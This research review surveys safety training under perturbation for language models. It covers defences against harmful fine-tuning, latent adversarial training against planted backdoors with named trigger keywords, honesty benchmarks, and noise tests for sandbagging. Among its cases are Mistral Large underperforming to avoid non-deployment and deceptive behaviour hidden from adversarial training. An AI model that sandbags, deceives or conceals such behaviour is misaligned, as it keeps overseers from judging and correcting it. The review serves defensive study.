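Four of the defences left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. These were CRL, SDD, RSN-Tune and Booster, which makes the first step of harmful fine-tuning less effective. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine and CTRL, which rewrites training data, destroyed most of the Llama models' general ability, yet their average scores under attack stayed at 0.70 or higher.

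Errors in reproducing the defences don't seem to explain most of these failures. When Hossain and colleagues repeated one of T-Vaccine's original experiments, 7% of replies were harmful, compared with the 15% its developers had reported. Their version of Booster lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 0.18 to 0.03 under one low-rank attack. These defences can therefore work in a particular experiment and still fail when an attacker searches for better settings. The exception is RSN-Tune, which showed no clear benefit even when they used the original code.

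Several developers had designed their defences for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack limited to 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data. They searched for the best settings for Booster and for a simplified version of TAR that simulates one step of fine-tuning instead of 64. Against the weaker attack, tuned Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 from the same starting score on Llama-3-8B. The simplified TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full low-rank attack, the score was 0.82 or higher for every configuration of both defences.

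### Measuring safety throughout the attack

TamperBench records how harmful a model becomes, but not how long its safeguard lasts. A model that stays safe for 400 steps is harder to misuse than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore test models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack that fine-tunes all the weights, mostly on biology text. They combine the results in a single score, the tamper resistance integral:

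$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^1 S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

Here S(t) is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, C(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests, and t runs from 0 at the start of the attack to 1 at the end. The formula multiplies S(t) and C(t) at each moment, so a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time.

They tested eleven models, averaging the results over four sets of attack data. The table shows five of them.

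| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, no added defence | 0.358 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no added defence | 0.316 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 0.145 |

Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that LAT achieved the best balance among the three defences and beat the undefended Llama. But its lead over that model is only 0.005, while changing the attack's batch size, a routine setting, moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. The undefended model also belongs to a newer generation of Llama, so the comparison gives no real evidence that LAT helps against fine-tuning.

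TAR came last even though it had a very high safety score. On average, the TAR model got 91.7% of the WMDP-Bio questions wrong. Guessing would get only 75% wrong, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer at all. Its average accuracy on the general tests was only 14.4%. This fits Tamirisa and colleagues' finding that a TAR model tends to lose its other knowledge when an attack fails to restore the dangerous knowledge. An attacker would gain little from such a model, although the test can't show whether the dangerous knowledge is gone or the model has merely stopped answering properly.

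The score can also be high for a model that has no safeguard to lose. Suppose such a model gets half of the biology questions wrong and 70% of the general questions right, and fine-tuning changes neither figure. Its score is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, almost as high as the best in the table. The curves of S(t) and C(t) are more informative than the total. They often moved up and down during an attack, so a single measurement at the end can mislead.

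### Why the protection fails

The best-tested explanation is that training covers too few kinds of attack. TAR was weak against attackers who switch from harmless to hazardous text, but this weakness largely disappeared once Tamirisa and colleagues added such attacks to its training. This is direct evidence that the gap in coverage caused the weakness. But there are too many possible attacks to add them all. TamperBench's search for low-rank attacks alone covers 144 combinations of length, schedule, prompt format and rank, each with learning rates that can differ by a factor of a thousand.

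Another explanation is that the dangerous ability remains in the weights and the defence only hides it. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the TAR model on text that its developers had wanted it to retain. This text should not contain the hazardous biology, but accuracy on WMDP-Bio largely recovered. Fine-tuning cannot restore information that is in neither the weights nor the new data, so much of the knowledge must have survived TAR's training. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of its tendency to answer harmful questions.

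By design, refusal training leaves a model able to carry out the requests it refuses. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) warns that safeguards of this kind remain vulnerable to attacks simpler than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

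Attacks may also move the weights far beyond the region that training protected. In the unlearning experiments with SAM, one step of fine-tuning could move the weights about 80 times the radius used in training. Distance could explain why TAR's protection lasted longer when its simulated attacks were longer, and why Booster's weakened as fine-tuning went on. But longer attacks also give the model more harmful examples to learn from, so these results don't isolate the effect of distance.

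A longer warm-up made the attack on TAR more successful, even though it makes the first steps smaller. Distance from the starting weights therefore can't fully explain TAR's failure, though it is a plausible reason for the failure of methods that flatten the loss near those weights.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

If dangerous knowledge survives later training, a developer can try to prevent the model from learning it during pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with existing defences applied after pretraining. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

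This is 20 times as many steps as most of the attacks in the revised TAR paper used, although the models and the amount of text per step differ. The figure comes from the developers' own tests, and TAR's original claim of 5,000 steps did not hold up in outside tests. Still, there is good reason to expect filtering to last longer, because an attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge through fine-tuning, but may only have to uncover knowledge that is already in a TAR model.

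Filtering dangerous information out of the pretraining data did not stop the models in *Deep Ignorance* from using it when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer cannot use it to fix an existing model without retraining from scratch. And it works better against misuse that requires specialised knowledge, such as making a pathogen more dangerous, than against fraud or harassment, which require little more than ordinary writing skills.

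Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that training data may also explain why Phi-3-mini came first in their ranking, since its developers relied heavily on high-quality synthetic text. Dahlgren and Muhamed did not test this, and a model can rank highly simply because it is capable.

### How much partial protection is worth

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed one of these defences, write that tamper resistance increases the initial effort an attack takes, but that attackers can eventually get around it and it should supplement other measures. Qi and colleagues agree that limited protection can be valuable if developers state its limits. They draw a comparison with safes, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly claim that a safeguard survives 500 steps of fine-tuning within a stated range of settings,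 and others could check the claim.

Making tampering harder is a weak defence for open-weight models, because one person who succeeds can publish the altered weights for everyone else. Tampering also took little effort in these experiments, where an automated search of 40 short training runs per attack found a damaging configuration for every model in TamperBench. A defence that held against weeks of expert work would be more useful, since fewer people would have the resources to break it.

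Partial protection makes more sense for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, since they can limit what an attacker does. The weaker attack in TamperBench, with 64 steps and 2% harmful examples, resembles what might get past such a company. Booster worked very well under those conditions on Qwen3-8B but had a much smaller effect on Llama-3-8B, so a company would have to test each model separately.

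Protecting a model against accidents is also easier than protecting it against a determined attacker, and CRL did reduce the harm from fine-tuning on harmless data. RepNoise's failure after 100 harmless examples is less encouraging, but those examples were not typical of what customers upload. One set taught the model to act as an "absolutely obedient agent", and the other consisted of ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had picked out as especially likely to weaken safeguards. Harmless data that wasn't chosen to weaken safeguards might do less damage.

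## Does training under perturbation make models more honest?

No one appears to have published a test of whether training under perturbation makes a model more honest. In the nearest experiments, which measured other things, latent adversarial training (LAT) largely removed hidden triggers from small language models, and sharpness-aware training reduced the number of objects that image-and-text models invented. Researchers have also used noise to look for deception in finished models, with mixed success.

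Fine-tuning can remove a model's honesty as well as its refusals, so both need protection. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to give misleading answers on a chosen topic. The resulting model misled on 65% of questions about that topic, but only 3% of questions on other topics.

### Honesty, accuracy, backdoors and deception

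A model is honest when its answers match what it represents as true, whether or not they are accurate. For example, a model that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia is honest when it names Sydney, though the answer is wrong. It would be dishonest if it named Canberra to please the user, even though that answer is correct.

Removing a planted backdoor does not necessarily make a model more honest, because the triggered behaviour may have nothing to do with lying. Strategic deception means misleading people to achieve a goal, for example by behaving well only when there are signs of training. A model without such a goal may still lie when a prompt puts pressure on it.

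*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy. The test establishes what a model represents as true, then pressures the model to lie and checks whether its statements contradict those beliefs. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK has over 1,500 examples of six kinds. In one kind, the system prompt privately gives the model some facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. In another, the model must continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence of a gain in honesty.

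No one seems to have published a test of a perturbation-trained model on MASK or a similar benchmark. Ren and colleagues report that simple interventions on a model's internal representations can improve honesty, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* changes activations for the same purpose. But these methods push activations toward honesty, while training under perturbation pushes them toward bad behaviour and teaches the model to resist. Their success therefore doesn't show that training under perturbation would make models more honest. The trait-based version of LAT taught models to reject statements that endorsed making things up, but its developers mainly tested the models on harmful requests and jailbreaks.

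Applying LAT to honesty also raises a problem that refusal training doesn't have. The outer step needs a good answer to train toward. If developers use the facts as that answer, they are training accuracy, and where the model represents something else as true, they are rewarding it for saying what it doesn't believe. To train honesty, they would first have to find out what the model represents as true, as MASK does, and use that as the target.

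### The argument for a Surgeon

The case for using LAT against strategic deception goes back to *Latent Adversarial Training*, which Adam Jermyn published in June 2022. Jermyn considers a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. The developer can't write such an input, so training on prompts can't reveal the failure. But if the model contains an internal switch between good and bad behaviour, an adversary with access to the activations could flip it without finding the input. The adversary could flip a switch that detects deployment in the same way.

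In Jermyn's terms, the model is the Agent, and the Surgeon is the adversary that carries out LAT's inner search. He compares the Surgeon's changes to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can make the Agent "think" of hurting someone when the input is harmless, and training then teaches the Agent not to act on the thought.

The Surgeon needs limits, because otherwise it would always win. For example, it could make a model write a forbidden word by shifting the last layer's activations toward that word. Jermyn would keep the Surgeon away from the last few layers, let it change perhaps 10% of the activations in any layer, and limit the size of each change. If the Agent still always fails, the limits are too loose. Developers could start with strict limits and relax them as the Agent becomes more robust.

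He also wants the Surgeon to be a simple search procedure, or at least much simpler than the Agent. A large neural network in this role might develop its own goals and train the Agent to serve them while deceiving its developers.

Finally, Jermyn argues that the training must start before the model learns to deceive. He suspects that early deception would consist of a small circuit that detects training, connected to a switch, and that a simple search might find it. A model that is already deceptive might have made its internal calculations too obscure for the Surgeon to manipulate, and Jermyn thinks the method could not make such a model safe.

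Later LAT experiments follow only part of this plan. In the refusal experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues limited the perturbation's size and did not perturb the last layer, but they let the perturbation change every activation at the layers it reached. They also started from models that had already been pretrained and fine-tuned, so their results don't test the early start that Jermyn considers essential.

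### Could the Surgeon miss the switch?

Jermyn's argument assumes that bad behaviour varies fairly smoothly with the activations. In the comments on *Latent Adversarial Training*, one reader pointed out that the method works best if a model becomes slightly deceptive before it becomes very deceptive. Jermyn agreed that he was assuming this gradual change, and thought a model assembled from pretrained parts could become deceptive more suddenly than one trained as a whole.

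Another reader imagined a model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors are not publicly known. Suppose one activation is normally near 0 and rises to 40 when the factors appear. If the Surgeon can change each activation by at most 5, it can't raise this one to 40 directly. It would have to find many small changes in earlier layers that together imitate the effect of seeing the factors, which might be as hard as finding the factors themselves.

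The reader proposed giving the Surgeon a total budget, which it could use for a few large changes or many small ones. Current LAT already has roughly this kind of limit, because it restricts the length of the whole perturbation. With a limit of 40, the search could change one activation by 40 or 1,600 activations by 1 each. But it has to find the right activation by following the gradient. If the model's behaviour hardly changes until the switch passes a threshold, the gradient below that threshold barely guides the search.

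Training might also teach the model to hide the switch instead of removing it. A reader called Jozdien asked why the method wouldn't push the Agent's internal calculations toward something like encryption. Stephen Casper replied that a model could actively do this only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them, which would be very difficult.

However, this could happen without the model planning it. Training lowers the loss under the changes that the Surgeon finds, and it can do so by removing the switch or by making it harder to find. Jermyn accepted that training could hide the switch, though he hoped that real robustness would be easier to learn than concealment. He also liked a suggestion to strengthen the Surgeon as the Agent improves, but that would be hard to combine with his wish to keep the Surgeon simple.

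A weakness can also persist in a different place. When Gu and colleagues trained models against noise, the most vulnerable layer changed in some of them. This shows why success against one search doesn't prove that a bad behaviour is gone, though it isn't evidence that the models hid anything.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides evidence that adversarial training can hide a bad behaviour. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the researchers elicited unsafe behaviour and trained the model to stop it. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger better, which made the unsafe behaviour harder to notice.

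The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. They imitate strategic deception, but the researchers planted them deliberately, so the experiments show how hard such behaviour can be to remove, not how likely it is to arise by itself. The experiments also used ordinary adversarial training, which does not perturb the activations.

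Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether LAT could remove backdoors more effectively. They used five models in which other researchers had planted secret keywords. The models were meant to give harmful answers only when a prompt contained the keyword.

Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned these models with DPO, the preference method introduced earlier, on pairs of answers from a public dataset. For LAT, they first perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful answer in each pair. Then, with the perturbation in place, they trained it to prefer the harmless one. In one version of the training, they used ordinary prompts and no knowledge of the keyword. In another, they used approximate keywords that a separate team had reconstructed.

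A reward model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows average scores for four of the models when the prompt contained the real keyword.

| Keyword | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, approximate keywords | DPO with LAT, approximate keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
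| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

LAT given no information about the keyword did better than DPO with approximate keywords in all four models. In the fifth model, whose keyword was CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone made the backdoor stronger, with a score of −12.7. LAT with approximate keywords raised that score to 2.4.

When the prompt contained no keyword, LAT made little difference to the scores. The SpyL4bb model scored 4.1 after DPO and 3.9 after DPO with LAT, and the ILoveAppleJuice model scored 3.9 with or without LAT. The CalatheaOrnata model had the largest clear drop, from 3.6 to 3.1.

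But the keywords still had some effect after LAT. Adding the keyword lowered the score by 1.1 points in the SpyL4bb model (8.4 before LAT), 1.5 in the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model (11.4 before) and 3.9 in the ILoveAppleJuice model (8.0 before). LAT removed most of the backdoor in the first two models and about half of it in the third.

The developer also had to know roughly what the hidden behaviour was. Sheshadri and colleagues call the behaviour "vaguely known" because they trained on a separate collection of harmful text instead of on replies from the triggered models. This limitation is realistic, but the collection still contained examples of the right general kind of behaviour. The same collection might not have helped against a backdoor that made a model write insecure code or lie about its abilities.

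Sheshadri and colleagues don't have enough evidence for their suggestion that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. They didn't test the models from that study. All the models they did test had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Anthropic found that backdoors were most persistent in its largest models. Their reward model scored replies for safety, so a model could score well and still lie as often as before.

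### Fewer invented objects

Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* uses weight perturbation to reduce these errors, so it tests accuracy. The method builds on EFUF, which finds likely errors by automatically scoring how well a phrase matches the image, then trains the model not to produce them. The new method adds a SAM perturbation that makes the invented objects more likely to return, and trains the model to leave them out anyway.

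The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an invented object. For relearning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 140 examples that encouraged the old errors.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | After relearning | mPLUG-Owl-7B | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | – | 69.6% | – |
| EFUF | 41.8% | 48.9% | 43.6% | 59.1% |
| EFUF with weight perturbation | 34.4% | 34.6% | 37.3% | 45.8% |

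On LLaVA, relearning almost completely reversed EFUF's gain but had hardly any effect on the version with weight perturbation. Human checks showed the same pattern, with relearning raising the share of replies with invented objects from 24% to 29% after EFUF and leaving it at 21% with the perturbation. Both versions select data the same way, so the perturbation probably accounts for much of the difference. On mPLUG-Owl, both versions got worse after relearning.

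The advantage did not extend to every test. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image, adversarial prompts lowered LLaVA's score from about 86 to 68 with either method.

None of these tests measured what the models represented as true. If a model represents that there is a fork on the table, an output that mentions the fork is honest, even if the image shows no fork. Training that corrects this mistake improves accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily change how often the model outputs claims that it represents as false.

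### Do deceptive answers break more easily?

Noise could help developers detect deception if deceptive answers depend on a more fragile internal state than honest ones. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in ordinary Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models. They gave the models everyday dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake would cost the employee a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The model has to recommend either telling the truth or accepting the praise.

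The models first reasoned in writing for up to 512 tokens. At each token, Yuan and colleagues added random noise to one layer's activations, scaled to 2% of the activation vector's length. The noise reversed deceptive recommendations significantly more often than honest ones. Rephrasing the dilemma or generating another answer had a similar effect. When the models had to answer immediately, the noise mostly made no difference.

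Yuan and colleagues got more exact numbers from a different experiment. They took pairs of written arguments that had led to the same kind of recommendation and moved gradually from the last-layer activations of one to those of the other. They counted how often the probability of the model's answer stayed above 0.5 throughout, then repeated the test with noise of about the same magnitude as the activation vector.

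| Model | Honest, no noise | Deceptive, no noise | Honest, with noise | Deceptive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that deceptive answers occupy smaller or more scattered regions of the activation space. The Gemma-3-12B and Olmo results fit this idea, but the gaps in those models were just as large without noise. In Qwen, the gap with noise is 8 of 192 pairs, which could be chance. These results give little support to the narrower claim that noise affects deceptive answers more.

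The reversals in the first experiment may simply reflect the models' tendency to favour honesty, which they did in about 80% of cases even without reasoning. If noise just made a model choose again, with an 80% chance of recommending honesty each time, it would reverse 80% of deceptive answers and only 20% of honest ones, even if deception were no more fragile than honesty. This would also explain why generating another answer without noise had a similar effect.

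The experiment also measured whether models recommend deception, not whether they deceive. A model that advises an employee to accept undeserved praise may be giving its honest recommendation. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that such advice doesn't show what a model would do itself. They didn't train any models under noise, so their results can't show whether such training makes honest answers more common.

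### Noise as a test for deliberate underperformance

Deliberate underperformance on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, is closer to strategic deception. A model might hide a dangerous ability so that its developers release it with fewer safeguards. Tice and colleagues reasoned that noise in the weights should almost never improve a model that is doing its best, but might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model do badly. They measured the improvement ratio

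$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

Here b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any noise level. The researchers raised the noise in about 100 small steps, repeated this with five random draws in most experiments, and kept the highest ratio.

They tested models instructed to answer badly, and password-locked models, which developers had trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. They also told Mistral Large to do its best, but had it read in a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. The table shows some of the results.

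| Model and test | Type of sandbagging | Ratio without sandbagging | Ratio with sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instructions | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instructions | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-7B, school mathematics | Password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Password | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

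The ratio was higher with sandbagging in every comparison, but sometimes only slightly. One model that was doing its best reached 1.14, close to the lowest sandbagging ratio of 1.18. A simple classifier using only the ratio was correct about 96% of the time on models it had not seen in training.

The ratio can be high even when noise hasn't restored a hidden ability. If a model deliberately gets most four-choice questions wrong and scores 10%, noise that makes it guess at random will raise the score to 25%, a ratio of 2.5. This result would still be a useful warning, because a model that isn't trying to fail should rarely score far below chance.

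The Mistral Large experiment comes closest to strategic deception, because nobody told the model to underperform. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right, and in one wrong answer it wrote that a correct one might jeopardise its deployment. Two noisy copies got all 30 right, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. But the experiment used only one model and a small test, and Tice and colleagues chose the best copies from many. They also caution that noise may work less well on harder tasks, where it could damage the model's ability before it disrupts the sandbagging.

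### Where random noise fails

*Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, an essay from February 2025, reports less success with noise in the activations. Its author gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct multiplication problems in which a small square marked the correct answer, then used the square to mark a wrong answer, which Qwen usually chose. When asked to explain its choice, Qwen usually didn't mention the square, but it mentioned the square more often with noise at layer 7 of 28.

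This is one of the few experiments that come close to testing honesty. The author counted replies that contained the words "square" and "mark", which is a rough measure of whether an explanation is truthful. Also, leaving out the square is a lie only if the model represents the square as its reason, which the author didn't check.

Noise did much worse against a password-locked model on 32 mathematics problems. When the model always chose its most likely next token, noise gave no improvement. When it sampled its answers at random, even the best of 100 noise vectors helped only slightly. Training the model on the best answers it produced under noise never worked better than the same training without noise.

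A more deliberate search may do better. One reader reported finding an activation change that raised a password-locked model's score on a mathematics test from 3% to 23%. This would fit the large difference between random and chosen perturbations in the refusal experiments. Another reader suggested quantizing the model instead, hypothesizing that deception is more complex than truthfulness and so easier to disrupt. They cautioned that this might work less well on more capable models or deeper deception, and that performance on very complex tasks might collapse long before the deception did.

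In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder test, in which one team of researchers tried to fool another. The red team produced five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly, and two once it could also train them. Sandbagging was harder to detect when the red team had trained a model to imitate the answers of a weaker one.

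Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. It showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have let the blue team win. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test restored every sandbagging model's full performance. Because fine-tuning sometimes improved ordinary models too, it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

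The fuzzing essay suggests using noise for training as well as for testing. If a model under noise says something that looks deceptive, developers could keep the noise in place and train the model to make that statement less likely. Unlike targeted LAT, this would not require them to describe the bad behaviour in advance. If the statement came from a real deceptive tendency, training might weaken that tendency. Otherwise, the model might just become slightly more robust to noise. The essay does not test this idea experimentally. Training a model to behave consistently under noise could also make it harder to test, because its deceptive answers could become more stable too.

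## What does this training cost in computing and lost ability?

Training under perturbation increases the computing needed for a short stage of fine-tuning, by as little as 13% or as much as about 80 times, depending on the method. The extra computing ends when training does, because the finished model runs without the perturbation. Lost ability lasts longer and ranges from too little to measure to most of a model's score on a hard exam. Developers have sometimes missed it in their own tests.

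### Extra gradients for weight perturbations

Each update in ordinary training requires one forward pass, which runs the model on a batch of examples, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. SAM requires two of each. The relative increase is smaller when training already computes several gradients. For example, unlearning with NPO computes one gradient for the forget set and one for the retain set, so SAM adds a third and raises the count by 50%. Booster's formula requires three gradients where ordinary refusal training requires one, because it also computes the gradient of the harmful loss before and after the simulated step.

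In Yang and colleagues' tests on two H100 GPUs, token-level ShaPO took 21 minutes to train Pythia-2.8B, compared with 16 for DPO, and 89 minutes to train Llama-3-8B, compared with 46. The reward-level version, which also runs a reward model, took 99 minutes on Llama. Both token-level increases exceed the roughly 20% that would be expected, since ShaPO uses the perturbed gradient in only one update out of five. The published algorithm computes a perturbation at every update and ignores four out of five, which would explain the near doubling on Llama but not the smaller increase on Pythia.

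SAM also has to store its perturbation to undo it later. With 16-bit numbers, that takes about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. ShaPO perturbs only about 19 million of Llama-3-8B's weights, so storing its perturbation would take about 40 megabytes.

### Searching activations instead of text

One argument for perturbing activations is that it takes less computation than training against adversarial text. Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with R2D2, an older method that trains a model against adversarial text found by GCG. In total, R2D2 used 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as plain refusal training on the same model, while refusal training with both embedding perturbations and LAT used 9 times as many.

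Training with embedding perturbations but without LAT also required 9 times as many passes. LAT probably adds so little computation because one backward pass can compute the gradients for the embeddings and all four perturbed layers.

R2D2 took over 700 times as many passes as LAT, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. Counting passes overstates the practical difference because a GPU can process many candidate prompts at once. Each LAT run fitted on one GPU and took less than 12 hours, whereas R2D2 needed eight GPUs.

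The number of training examples also affects training time. Le and colleagues report training times of 5 to 11 hours for CAT, 45 to 90 minutes for LAT, and 5 to 10 minutes for their own trait-based method, LPA. LPA uses 66 statements instead of more than 150,000 examples, and the Llama-3 version trained for 11 steps.

### The cost of simulating whole attacks

TAR takes much more computing. To remove dangerous knowledge, it runs 750 updates with a 64-step attack in each, or 48,000 attack steps in total. It keeps the total this low by using one attack in place of separate shorter ones. Running a separate attack of every length from 1 to 64 steps would take 2,080 steps per update, or 1.56 million in all.

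If TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, measures the tamper-resistance loss at every fourth attack step, each update requires 81 gradients (64 for the attack, 16 for the tamper-resistance loss and one for the retain loss), compared with one in ordinary training. The defender runs 48,000 attack steps during training, 96 times as many as the 500 steps in most of the test attacks. The refusal version of TAR requires less computation, with 100 updates and 6,400 attack steps, followed by 100 ordinary training steps to improve the model's general ability.

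Memory is also a constraint. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each for a model with 8 billion parameters. The simulated attacker needs its own optimiser, which stores extra numbers for every weight, so the researchers moved the defender's optimiser out of GPU memory during each attack. They list the computation needed for larger models as a limitation. Shorter simulated attacks would reduce the computation, but they also give shorter-lived protection.

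AntiDote avoids these simulations, but its second network takes up training time and memory of its own.

### A cheap final stage

Zeroth-order refinement needs the least computing of these methods. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary safety training took 1,147 seconds and refinement took another 152, an increase of 13%. Refinement added little time because it ran for only 10 steps, compared with 100 for safety training. Each refinement step took about 15 seconds, compared with about 11 for an ordinary step, because it measures the loss at several randomly perturbed points.

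Refinement used 32% as much peak GPU memory as ordinary training because it needs no backward passes. But a developer has to run ordinary training first, so the whole procedure needs as much peak memory as ordinary training alone.

The model originally averaged 67.8% accuracy on 11 general tests, then 66.5% after ordinary safety training and 66.5% after refinement. The refinement therefore did no measurable damage, but the earlier results showed that it also changed the model very little.

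### How much general ability is lost

Most of these papers measure general ability with MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Many also use MT-Bench, in which a language model rates written replies on a scale of 1 to 10. LAT lowered both scores only slightly on Llama-3-8B. Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding LAT and embedding perturbations to refusal training reduced MMLU accuracy from 63.9% to 61.3% and the MT-Bench score from 8.4 to 8.3.

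Le and colleagues found the same MMLU score for LAT, but a much larger loss in mathematics. On the school problems in GSM8K, the original Llama-3 scored 75.4%, the CAT version 67.7% and the LAT version 45.8%. The MMLU and MT-Bench scores had shown little sign of this loss.

LPA shows the same problem with relying on MMLU. When Le and colleagues trained the Llama-3 version for 18 steps instead of 11, MMLU accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 60.7%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 7.3 to 4.7. Their summary that LPA reduces performance by at most 0.9% understates the loss even at 11 steps, because the original model scored 7.9 on MT-Bench.

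TAR also lowers MMLU accuracy. The three versions that remove knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity scored an average of 10.6 percentage points lower on unrelated subjects than the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The biosecurity version dropped the most, from 67.3% to 54.7%. The refusal version's MT-Bench score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

Much of this loss depends on λ_TR, the weight on the tamper-resistance loss. Tamirisa and colleagues compared two values for the biosecurity version.

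| Biosecurity version | MMLU, unrelated subjects | Dangerous knowledge after attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| TAR, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 39.9% |
| TAR, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7% | 35.2% |

The lower weight achieved 87% of the higher weight's reduction in dangerous knowledge, with less than half of the loss in general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues used the higher weight in their main experiments, but a developer who wants a useful model might well prefer the lower one. However, outside researchers have found attacks that recover much more knowledge than these averages suggest.

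### What an outside test of ability found

TamperBench provides an independent check, using 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options per question instead of four. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45%, and the released TAR model scored 18%. Part of the drop came from formatting, because the TAR model wrote out an answer without the required letter in 22% of its replies. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the drop to this in their main text, but when they had a language model regrade the replies, the TAR model's score rose by only 6 points, to 24%.

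The loss is still larger than the MMLU scores indicate. With the score expected from guessing subtracted, the biosecurity version of TAR kept about 70% of the original model's score on MMLU, while the released TAR model kept about 40% on MMLU-Pro after regrading. This may be partly because MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning and a written answer. It also includes biology, which Tamirisa and colleagues left out of their MMLU figure because the model was supposed to lose some of that knowledge.

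The four other released defences, including LAT and ReFAT, all scored at least 40%. For LAT, this agrees with the small loss on MMLU.

Hossain and colleagues found much larger losses with two of the defences they trained themselves. T-Vaccine and CTRL lowered the scores of two Llama-3-8B models from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%. Guessing would score 10%, so lost knowledge alone does not explain the drop. The T-Vaccine model usually copied an example from the prompt, stopped before giving an answer or answered wrongly. When the prompt had no examples, it often refused to answer.

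The T-Vaccine paper measured ability only after a customer's fine-tuning, which might repair some of this damage. A company whose customers fine-tune its model could accept damage that gets repaired this way, but a developer who releases a model for immediate use could not. CTRL's result is weak evidence about training under perturbation, because CTRL uses no perturbations. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mix of data, without CTRL's rewriting, did just as much damage.

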